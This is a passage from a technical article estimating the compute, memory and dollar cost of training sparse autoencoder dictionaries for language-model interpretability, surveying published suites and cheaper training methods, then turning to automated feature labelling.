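Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. With the weight and its gradient, that makes four numbers per weight, or 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. Each additional feature in the example adds 8,192 weights, which take up 131 kilobytes.

A dictionary with 65,536 features needs 8.6 GB and fits easily on one H100, but one with a million features needs 137 GB, which is too much. The limit is about 610,000 features, and lower in practice, because the GPU also has to hold the feature values for the current batch. OpenAI's dictionary has 16 million features. Even at the example model's width, its weights and their training state would take 2.2 terabytes, enough to fill 28 H100s. Gao and colleagues split the dictionary into 512 parts.

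Training speed depends on how the work is split across processors. If each processor holds the whole dictionary and works on its own share of the batch, the processors have to combine all their gradients after every step, which for the Gemma dictionary above means about 3.8 GB every 45 milliseconds. If each processor instead holds a share of the features, they only have to add up their partial reconstructions, about 59 MB. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided the features for all but their narrowest dictionaries. An SAE has only two matrices, so Gao and colleagues couldn't use two common ways of splitting up a language model, one of which is to place its layers on different processors. At their largest scale, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

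### What multiplies the bill

A single dictionary covers one site in one layer at one width and one level of sparsity, so researchers usually train more than one. They train at several layers because a model represents different things at different depths, and at several sites because attention and MLP blocks compute different things. They vary the width and sparsity because no one knows the right values in advance. They also repeat some runs with another random seed to see which features recur. In Yeung's test on GPT-2 small, fewer than a quarter did.

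The table gives the training cost for the example model, assuming 8 billion tokens per dictionary, the dense count, 400 trillion FLOP per second and $3 per GPU-hour. Each row includes the choices in the rows above it.

| Choice | Factor | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, 65,536 features | – | 18 | $54 |
| All 32 layers | 32 | 570 | $1,700 |
| Three sites in each layer | 3 | 1,700 | $5,200 |
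| Five levels of sparsity | 5 | 8,600 | $26,000 |
| Three random seeds | 3 | 26,000 | $77,000 |
| A second set, four times as wide | 5 | 129,000 | $390,000 |

The forward passes that supply the activations take 89 GPU-hours in every row, provided the team records all sites at once and either stores the activations or trains all the dictionaries together. They are the largest item in the first row and negligible in the last.

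Few teams train every combination of settings. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's suite for its Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries with two widths and two levels of sparsity at every layer, and a larger selection at only four layers. The largest model, with 62 layers, still has about 1,400 dictionaries, not counting repeats of one setting with other seeds. The team also trained each dictionary a little further to make a copy for the chat version of the model. Dictionaries that span several layers take even more compute, because the dense compute grows with the square of the number of layers.

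A sparse dictionary is specific to one set of weights, so each new model incurs the full training cost again. Google trained a complete suite of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and another for Gemma 3.

### The large suites of 2024

OpenAI's largest dictionary has 16 million features and covers one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's width, but at the example model's width, training with dense matrix multiplications would take 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. GPT-4 is probably wider, which would raise this figure, but the team's sparse kernels reduced the computation required. They stopped training while the dictionary was still improving because they lacked the compute to continue.

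Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the residual stream partly because its activations have fewer dimensions than those inside the MLP block, so training takes less compute. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token on average. Anthropic didn't disclose the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate how much the training cost.

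Much of the compute for Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary went into dead features, which they defined as features that stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2% of features were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest was 32 times as wide as the smallest but therefore had only about 11 times as many living features. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the living ones miss. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute.

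For Gemma Scope, Google trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of two smaller models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB (23 petabytes) of activations and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

That last figure can be checked against the published settings. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The suite covers about 450 combinations of model, layer, site and width, and each dictionary trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. By the 12dM formula, training one dictionary for every combination would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The suite has more than 2,000 dictionaries, or four or five per combination, so training them all would take 15 to 19% of GPT-3's compute. Running the Gemma models adds about 0.3 percentage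 points. Discarded runs could easily account for the rest, so the figure is credible.

Google's announcement put the same compute at about 15% of what was used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which agrees with the figure of 20% of GPT-3's compute, or 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. On H100s at the rate assumed here, the job would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost around $130,000, or more if all the arithmetic had to be done at 32-bit precision.

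If every combination had the same number of sparsity levels, the 126 combinations with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B took about half of the compute, and only six combinations with a million features took another 30%.

### The suites of 2025 and 2026

Gemma Scope 2 covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The first suite needed about a fifth as much storage. If the team again used around 8 billion tokens per dictionary, training the ordinary SAEs at every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model took more than 5 × 10²² FLOP by the dense count. That is close to the total for the first Gemma Scope, and it excludes the transcoders and the other four models.

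*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a suite of 544 dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen team trained, covering every layer of seven models, including a dense one with 27 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models. The team trained only on the residual stream, at widths of about 32,000 to 131,000, and Alibaba Cloud reports half a billion tokens of training data. If each dictionary was trained on these tokens once, the suite took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 570 GPU-hours, including the forward passes. That is roughly an eightieth of the compute used for Gemma Scope, for about a quarter as many dictionaries.

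The number of tokens explains most of the difference, since Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on 8 to 32 times as many. *Qwen-Scope* reports that almost all its SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features, so half a billion tokens were enough for nearly all the features in those SAEs to activate. It is harder to tell whether they were enough to learn the rarer features well.

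In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), another group at Alibaba, trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3, whereas most Qwen-Scope dictionaries are for base models. They used 14 H20 GPUs, a slower Nvidia chip, and 5 to 9 billion tokens per dictionary. Their settings imply about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take those GPUs about a month at 40% of peak speed. They finished the dictionaries for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but have so far covered only nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, and they say that training takes a lot of compute.

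Individuals can now afford to train small suites of dictionaries. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has one dictionary for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, each trained on 110 million tokens of code. Based on the dense operation count, training the suite takes about 16 GPU-hours, including the forward passes, and costs about $50. The dictionaries specialise in code, and an earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstructs the model's reasoning text better than the final version. *REINS-SAE*, released with a paper on steering, includes dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3.5-4B, with 20,480 features each.

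| Model studied | Coverage | Widths | Tokens per dictionary | Estimated dense compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One layer | Up to 16 million | 40 billion for the widest | 3 × 10²² or more for the widest |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | 1 to 34 million | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Gemma 2 | Every layer of two models, three sites | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | 5 to 6 × 10²² |
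| Gemma 3 | Every layer of five models, several sites | 16,000 to 1 million | Assumed to be 8 billion | More than 5 × 10²² for part of the suite |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly base | Every layer of seven models, one site | 32,000 to 131,000 | 0.5 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen3, chat | Two models complete, one in part | 16,000 to 65,000 | 5 to 9 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen3.8-27B, code only | Every layer, one site | 41,000 | 0.11 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

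### How the error falls with compute

Researchers use scaling laws to decide how to allocate compute. They train many small dictionaries, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger ones. For a fixed activation size, compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a wider dictionary means fewer training steps. On Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

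For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the error is the share of variance that the dictionary does not reproduce. At one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, the error is about 31%, and a hundred times as much compute lowers it to about 24%. The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error above 9% takes nearly 4,000 times the compute.

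Gao and colleagues had doubts about using this curve to choose a width, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and can reach a lower error without having better features. They also trained dictionaries until further training no longer improved them, and fitted the remaining error to the width and the number of active features. With 32 active features, the fit gives an error of 45% at 65,536 features and 36% at a million. At 16 million it gives 30%, though this extrapolates well beyond the dictionaries used for the fit. In this fit, the error doesn't fall below 20% at any width.

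Wider dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the dictionary's width. Sixteen times the width therefore takes about six times the tokens and nearly 100 times the compute, and in this case it lowers the error by nine percentage points. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 at the original width lowers the error by about eight points with almost no extra compute. But people then have to interpret four times as many features per token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple descriptions based on token patterns fitted the features less well.

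By this measure, Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries may have had too little training. They are 64 times as wide as the narrowest, but Google trained them on only four times as many tokens. Scaling tokens as M^0.65 would require about 15 times as many. The comparison is rough because Google used a different model and a different type of SAE.

Gao and colleagues expect the 0.65 exponent to stop holding at some point, because the average feature gets less and less training if the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features.

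### How many features would be enough

The main reason to use a wider dictionary is to capture rare concepts. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a direction for a common concept lowers it far more than an equally good direction for a rare one. Training therefore favours common concepts when the number of features is limited. McDougall and colleagues note that narrower dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones contain.

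The extra compute needed to capture rarer concepts depends on how common different concepts are. Suppose concepts follow the same pattern as words, where the thousandth most common appears about a tenth as often as the hundredth. To capture concepts ten times as rare, a dictionary has to be ten times as wide. It also has to be trained on ten times as many tokens for those concepts to appear as many times as the more common ones did, so the compute rises a hundredfold. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in 8 billion tokens, but about five times in half a billion.

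The usual test for dead features can also mislabel features for rare concepts. A working feature for a very rare concept would stay inactive through most samples of 10 million tokens, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams would have counted it as dead.

Extra width doesn't always add new concepts, however, because a feature in a narrow dictionary can split into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. Templeton et al. describe a feature for popular tourist attractions in their million-feature dictionary, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in their 34-million-feature dictionary. A researcher looking for deception gains nothing from this finer division of landmarks. He et al. found that on Qwen3-1.7B's attention outputs, dictionaries with 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. They suggest that the wider dictionaries split stable features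 into less consistent ones.

The remaining reconstruction error doesn't show how many features are missing, because part of it may be noise or structure that a sum of directions can't represent. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about its structure. Lieberum and colleagues said the field had no agreed measure of dictionary quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this a year later.

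Sixteen million features were clearly not enough for GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Their other measures generally improved with width, which supports training larger dictionaries. Google suggested when it announced Gemma Scope that a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features. That range is too wide to base a budget on, since a billion features would require a thousand times the dense computation of a million, even without any extra tokens.

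### Cost relative to pretraining

Training dictionaries with 65,536 features at all 32 layers of the example model, on 8 billion tokens each, takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 0.1% of the roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP Meta used to train the model on about 15 trillion tokens. Gemma Scope's share was 15% because it included more sites, widths and levels of sparsity, covered a second model, and was compared with the pretraining compute of a model that had about half as much pretraining data.

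It is not settled whether this share grows or shrinks as models get larger. If the width stays at 16 times the activation size, a dictionary grows in proportion to the layer it describes. The share then depends only on how many tokens the dictionaries and the model each train on, and it shrinks as developers use more pretraining data.

Larger models may need proportionally wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that, with the same number of active features, the larger models needed more total features to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened.

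Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens, which takes 100 times the compute. If the number of features needed, M, also grows tenfold, and the tokens needed to train the dictionary grow as M^0.65, a dictionary for one layer takes about 96 times the compute, nearly the same increase as for pretraining. The larger model has roughly twice as many layers, so covering all of them takes about 200 times the compute, and the ratio of dictionary compute to pretraining compute doubles. If the number of features grows only in proportion to the activation size, covering every layer takes about 16 times the compute, and the ratio falls to about a sixth of its original value. No published measurement shows which assumption about the number of features is closer to the truth for the largest models.

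## Ways to make dictionary training cheaper

The prices in the last section assume that a team trains on fresh activations throughout, multiplies every weight for every token, uses 32-bit numbers and trains a separate dictionary for every layer. Researchers have found ways to avoid all four. For a single dictionary of ordinary width on the example model, the best-tested methods cut compute to less than a quarter with little measured loss of quality. Training fewer dictionaries would save more on a large suite, but most of the evidence comes from small models.

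### Using less data

A team can store a small buffer of activations and train the dictionary on it repeatedly. This saves disk space and forward passes of the language model, though training the dictionary takes as long as before. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tested how small the buffer can be. They trained dictionaries on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with four widths from about 16,000 to 128,000 features and three training lengths of up to 1.28 billion tokens. For each combination they tried eight buffer sizes, from one fresh activation per training token down to 1/128 as many.

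Explained variance rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. The team counted a buffer as large enough if it came within half a percentage point of the best result. At the longest training length, a dictionary with 16,000 features needed 20 million activations, and each doubling of the number of features roughly doubled the requirement, up to 160 million for 128,000 features. Storage therefore fell by a factor of 64 for the smallest dictionary (from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes) and by a factor of 8 for the largest.

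An activation contributes less each time the dictionary sees it again. Koriagin and colleagues describe this with an effective count, the number of fresh activations that would be worth as much as the repeated buffer:

effective count = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations in the buffer, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. In the team's fit it falls with width, from about 17 at 32,000 features to 8 at 128,000. Suppose a dictionary with 32,000 features trains on 1.28 billion tokens from a buffer of 40 million. It goes through the buffer 32 times, so R is 31:

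40 million × [1 + 16.7 × (1 − e^(−31/16.7))] ≈ 600 million

Training on the repeated buffer is equivalent to training on less than half of 1.28 billion fresh activations. But more data adds little at this stage, and by the fitted curve, repetition lowers explained variance by only 0.6 percentage points. A buffer of 10 million activations could never be equivalent to more than about 177 million fresh ones, however long training lasted.

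The team didn't measure running time, but we can estimate it with the formulas from earlier sections. Running the example model on 1.28 billion tokens takes about 14 GPU-hours, and training a dictionary with 32,000 features on the resulting activations takes 1.4. With a buffer of activations from 40 million tokens, the model runs for less than half an hour, so the total falls from about 16 GPU-hours to 2. The saving is proportionally smaller for wide dictionaries, which take more compute to train, and for teams that already share one set of activations among many dictionaries.

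A dictionary trained with replay can't learn a concept that is missing from the buffer. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs on average once in 100 million tokens would have a 67% chance of being absent from a buffer of 40 million, but would almost certainly appear in 1.28 billion. Its presence or absence would hardly change explained variance. This is a concern for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviour.

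The team's other tests were inconclusive. At all three widths tested, language models described the features with close to their best accuracy only when the buffer was two to four times the recommended size, though the differences were small. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general one stays inactive, got worse with larger buffers at two of the widths. The required buffer size also depends on the text. In runs of 640 million tokens, it was 80 million activations for mathematical text and 40 million for Python code. The team trained only once at each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

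Restricting the text to one subject can reduce the data much further. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the same models were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance, and their features included taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. The features that the paper lists from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Forward passes on 49 million tokens take about half a GPU-hour with the example model.

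The comparison favours the specialised dictionaries because Gemma Scope has to cover every kind of text with the same number of features. Specialised dictionaries are a good choice for studying medical answers but a poor one for monitoring a general assistant. The choice of training text matters even for general dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which dictionaries trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chats did.

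### Doing less arithmetic

Dense training takes 12dM FLOP per token, split equally among six matrix multiplications, and most of this compute goes to inactive features. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU programs that process only the active features, for four of the six multiplications and found a shortcut for another. The encoder's forward pass has to stay dense because it must compute every feature to determine which are active. That leaves 2dM FLOP per token, reducing compute by a factor of up to six. In the example, the 18 GPU-hours for a dictionary with 65,536 features would fall to three at best.

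Sparse kernels compute the same result as dense ones apart from rounding, so they don't reduce quality. Their speedup is below the theoretical limit because the GPU has to fetch scattered rows of a large matrix. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured a 2.9-fold speedup per training step on 128 GPUs for transcoders that span several layers. Much of this came from dividing the work so that the GPUs exchange only each token's active features instead of adding up full reconstructions. That change made a step 1.9 times as fast even with dense multiplication.

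Some dictionaries learn a threshold for each feature and start training with many features active. Their training has to begin with dense multiplication and switch to sparse multiplication once few enough features are active.

As training needs less arithmetic, other operations take up a larger share of the time. In the common BatchTopK design, each training step has to search 100 million to a billion numbers to find the largest feature values in the batch. *Prof-K* (2026) does this in a single pass through the data and saves 0.6 to 2.1 GPU-hours per billion training tokens. For comparison, all the matrix multiplications for a dictionary with 65,536 features take about 2.2 GPU-hours per billion tokens by the dense count.

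A Switch SAE also reduces the remaining dense step. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) splits the dictionary into smaller ones, called experts as in mixture-of-experts language models. A small router chooses one expert for each activation, and the encoder computes only that expert's features. With N experts, training takes about 12dM/N FLOP per token. In the example, a million features divided among 16 experts would take as much compute as an ordinary dictionary with 65,536 features. All the experts still have to fit in memory.

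On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary dictionaries with about a tenth of the compute, but they were less accurate with the same number of features. Only one expert processes each activation, so several experts have to learn the same common features, and 5 to 10% of features had a near-duplicate. The loss of accuracy was slight in the residual stream, where explained variance on Gemma 2 2B was 95.5% instead of 96.1%, but much larger for some MLP and attention outputs. In the worst case, the share of the language model's performance that the reconstruction preserved fell from 89% to 70%.

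Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, got a less favourable result on the same layer of GPT-2. Their Switch SAE, with 32 experts of 768 features each, did no better than an ordinary dictionary with 768 features in total, which takes the same compute. They attribute this to duplicated features. To reduce the duplication, they use at least two experts for each activation, keep the largest feature values among them, and make each expert's features less alike. This version had 37 to 43% less error than the next-best method when 32 to 128 features were active, and using more than two experts added little.

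The two studies conflict on whether using a single expert per token is worthwhile, and neither settles this for large models because both rely mainly on GPT-2. An ordinary dictionary with 768 features is also a weak baseline, since it is no wider than the activations. Teams training a million features or more on many GPUs have the most to gain from testing this design, because each GPU can hold its own experts.

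### Fitting a wider dictionary into memory

At 32-bit precision, the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps take up half of the training memory for each weight. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study from Goodfire, tested eleven combinations of number formats on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B.

Neither storing the weights in 16 bits nor multiplying in 8 bits did measurable harm, but storing the optimizer state in low precision did. The table gives the memory and time for a dictionary with about a million features on one H100, which has 79 GiB of usable memory. The error is relative to full precision and was measured for dictionaries with 32,768 features on unusually large activations. All rows except the first use 16-bit weights.

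| Optimizer state | Memory | Time per step | Error on large activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (full precision) | Does not fit | – | 1.0 |
| 16 bits | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 s | 1.2 (one run) |
| 8 bits | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 s | 23.5 |
| 8 bits, stochastic rounding | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 s | 2.1 |
| 4 bits | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 s | 24.4 |

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. A small change to a running average stored this way is often less than half the gap between neighboring values, and ordinary rounding discards every such change. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small changes are preserved on average. It takes 1.6% more time and no extra memory.

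The large activations in this test come from the first token of each sequence. In Gemma they are about 14 times as large as ordinary ones, and the study excluded them from training. On the training data, the 8-bit dictionaries were only slightly worse than the full-precision ones, explaining 80.6% of the variance instead of 81.5%.

The standard benchmark, SAEBench, did not detect this failure. It trains small classifiers on a dictionary's features, here for 113 tasks, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, 8-bit optimizer state lowered the average score by 0.003, while full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.006. A test of steering through the features found no clear difference either. The affected tokens make up a fraction of a percent of the text, so their errors barely change the average.

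Learned thresholds caused another failure that didn't show up in the training loss. With identical settings, a full-precision dictionary had 17 active features per token and an 8-bit one had 70. Keeping full-precision optimizer state for the thresholds alone largely fixed this, though the evidence comes from a single shorter run.

Very large activations can also degrade dictionaries trained at ordinary precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) handles the strongest direction in the activations separately and restores it after reconstruction. This reduced the damage to the language model's predictions by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

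Recomputation can save memory by computing each training step's very large table of feature values in blocks and recomputing each block when needed, instead of storing the whole table. In Goodfire's tests, this halved memory use and lengthened each step by 31 to 39%. The training objective stays the same, so quality shouldn't suffer.

Using 8-bit optimizer state and recomputation together, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary of 1,048,576 features on one H100 that also held Gemma 2 2B. The run lasted only 200 steps, enough to show that a dictionary of this size fits in memory. The study did not measure the quality of its features, having tested quality only up to 524,288 features. Training would also be slow, taking 53 hours for a billion tokens at 0.78 seconds per 4,096 tokens.

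The example model's activations are 1.8 times as wide as Gemma 2 2B's. If memory use grows in proportion to width, a million features would need about 81 GiB and wouldn't fit on one H100, even without the language model. Half a million features would need about 41 GiB and leave enough room for the language model.

These savings also take engineering work. At first, all eleven combinations hit the same width limit, because a few small quantities kept at 32 bits made the program convert the largest table to 32 bits as well. Fixing this bug halved the peak memory. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reduces the number of parameters in the dictionary, but its main test used only 210,000 activations from a model with 70 million parameters.

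### Training fewer dictionaries

Neighbouring layers of a language model have similar activations, so one dictionary may be able to serve several of them. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the average angle between the activations of different layers, grouped the most similar layers and trained one dictionary per group. For each training token, they used the activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. To choose the number of groups, they took the largest angular distance within each group and averaged it over all groups. Quality fell faster once this average passed 0.2, so they used the smallest number of groups that kept it below 0.2.

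Sharing one dictionary within each group of layers left six to nine groups in three Pythia models with 12 to 24 layers and 160 million to 1 billion parameters. This reduced the compute, including the forward passes, by 43 to 54%, and raised the share of variance that the dictionaries failed to reproduce by about 1.5 percentage points. Training a smaller dictionary for every layer with the same total compute was worse. Replacing activations with the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 7.1 to 8.1%, compared with 5.9 to 6.4% for the grouped dictionaries.

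Dividing the layers into groups of equal size worked almost as well, and on the smallest model it raised the loss less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sharing dictionaries rather than from how the layers are grouped, so a team can probably skip the search for the best groups. For the example model, training 16 dictionaries instead of 32 would reduce the total for all layers from about 660 to 370 GPU-hours and halve the number of features to label. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they used a language model to judge how interpretable the features were, on a sample of just 64 per dictionary.

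A team that wants a separate dictionary for each layer can still save compute by starting from one it has already trained. According to the same paper, an earlier study found that dictionary weights transfer between layers in both directions, though reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart. The best starting point is therefore a dictionary from a neighbouring layer.

Dictionaries also transfer between the base and chat versions of a model. Ghilardi and colleagues cite results showing this for the first two generations of Gemma, and Google relied on it for the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. Transfer can save at most half the cost if a team has to train the base model's set itself, and nearly all of the cost if a public set exists. The missing refusal features are a reason to train the transferred dictionary a little further on chats and then check for the features that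 the study needs.

A single dictionary can also cover several levels of sparsity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) measures the reconstruction error at several numbers of active features in the same training step. With 65,536 features, each step took 1.3% longer than for a single level, so one run could replace the five in the last section's price table for little more than the price of one. The timing test used batches of 64 activations, far fewer than in a normal run.

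All of these methods have passed reconstruction tests, but a shared or transferred dictionary might reproduce activations well and still merge features that separate dictionaries would keep apart. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that comparisons of layer transfer, shared dictionaries and routing have not yet established what structure these methods preserve.

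### A procedure for one GPU

Suppose a researcher has one H100 and wants a dictionary with 65,536 features for one layer of the example model. The savings below are in order of risk to quality, lowest first.

1. Look for an existing dictionary. He and colleagues have published Llama Scope, which covers every layer of this model. Measure its splice cost on the texts to be studied, which is the rise in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.089 for a dictionary on this model, equivalent to about 9% higher perplexity, a common measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the existing dictionary does about as well and has the features needed, there is no reason to train another.
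2. Choose text that resembles the situation under study, including conversations if the model is a chat model. If a dictionary for the base model or a neighbouring layer exists, start from its weights.
3. Record 80 million activations and go through them 16 times. The recording takes 0.9 GPU-hours and 655 gigabytes of disk space, and training takes another 2.9 GPU-hours by the dense count. At $3 per GPU-hour the total is about $11, compared with $51 for the same training on fresh activations.
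4. Check the disk before installing sparse kernels. Dense training already reads about 1 gigabyte per second from the buffer. Kernels that made it six times as fast would need 6 gigabytes per second, so a slow disk would cancel the gain.
5. Lower the precision only if the dictionary doesn't fit. With 65,536 features it fits easily at 32 bits. For a wider one, switch to 16-bit weights first, then use recomputation, then 16-bit optimizer state. Use 8-bit state last, with stochastic rounding and full precision for any learned thresholds.
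6. Share a dictionary between layers only if the study needs many layers.

The researcher should then measure the splice cost on text that was not in the buffer, and the reconstruction error separately for first tokens and for the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Counting the active features is also useful, since the number may differ from the setting. The most direct check for a rare concept is to collect a few dozen passages that contain it and see whether any feature activates on them but not on similar passages without it. If none does, the buffer may have contained too few examples, and adding text that contains the concept is cheaper than widening the dictionary. A second run with another seed shows roughly how much the results vary by chance, and it costs only about $9 because the activations are already on disk.

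## Labelling features and reading activations in words

A newly trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. It may contain a feature for deception, but nobody can find it by name until someone has read the texts that activate each feature and described what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this labelling the longest stage of work with a dictionary, and the stage where the process becomes less reliable.

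At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 40 working years to label a million features, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. A short description costs about 0.02 cents, but checking it properly can cost more than 30 times as much.

### Collecting examples

The first step is to run a large body of text through the model and the dictionary and record where each feature activates. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens, which the example model could process in about seven minutes of GPU time.

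That is too little text for rare features. In a dictionary with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. This was partly because the passages were only 256 tokens long. With passages of 1,024 tokens, only 5% of features stayed inactive. The choice of text also mattered. Even with short passages, only 1% stayed inactive on a collection closer to the dictionary's training data. A feature without examples gets no label, and this is most likely to happen to features for rare behaviour.

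Anthropic used 100 million tokens and had millions of features to label. For each feature, the team wanted the tokens with the highest activations and a random sample ten times as large, so that people could also see weaker activations. If the first number were 20, a million features would need 220 million examples, more than twice as many as there are tokens in the dataset. One token can serve as an example for many features, but each feature's examples lie scattered across the whole dataset. The engineers therefore divided the work in several passes:

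1. Each job takes one part of the dataset and one group of features. It reads the saved activations and keeps the strongest examples and a random sample for each feature.
2. A second set of jobs, one for each group of features, merges these lists into a final selection.
3. Each example also needs the feature's activation on the surrounding tokens. At first, each job loaded the model's activations for its own features' examples, but it had no easy way to read only the data it needed. The engineers added a pass in which each job goes through one part of the dataset and writes a separate file for each group of features.
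4. A final pass reads these files, computes the remaining feature activations and writes out the data for display.

At the example model's width, computing a million features for 100 million tokens takes only about 0.6 GPU-hours. Most of the difficulty comes from reading and regrouping 820 gigabytes of activations.

### Writing the descriptions

A language model then reads some of the examples and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 passages for each feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked. When they chose only the examples with the strongest activations, the descriptions were precise but missed many of the weaker cases. When they spread the examples evenly over the whole range of activation strengths, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to be useful.

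Each passage was 32 tokens long, so the labelling model couldn't identify a feature that depends on text much earlier in a conversation. Passages of 1,024 tokens would solve this, but they contain 32 times as much text, and the cost would rise almost in proportion.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, give a formula for the cost of a description:

cost per feature = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

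P_in and P_out are the prices of an input token and an output token. T_prompt is the length of the instructions, T_feature the length of the feature's examples, and T_out the length of the answer. In their own method, these lengths were 993, 237 and 33 tokens. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens at the time:

(1,230 × 0.15 + 33 × 0.60) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0002

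The instructions make up four-fifths of the input and are the same for every feature, so using a provider that discounts repeated text would lower the cost considerably.

At these prices, labelling the features of GPT-2 small, about 319,000 across 13 dictionaries, would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o costs nearly 17 times as much, but Boggust and colleagues found little benefit from using it to both write and check descriptions for a sample of 520 features. With ordinary English descriptions, both models scored 0.86 at telling activating passages from others. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B.

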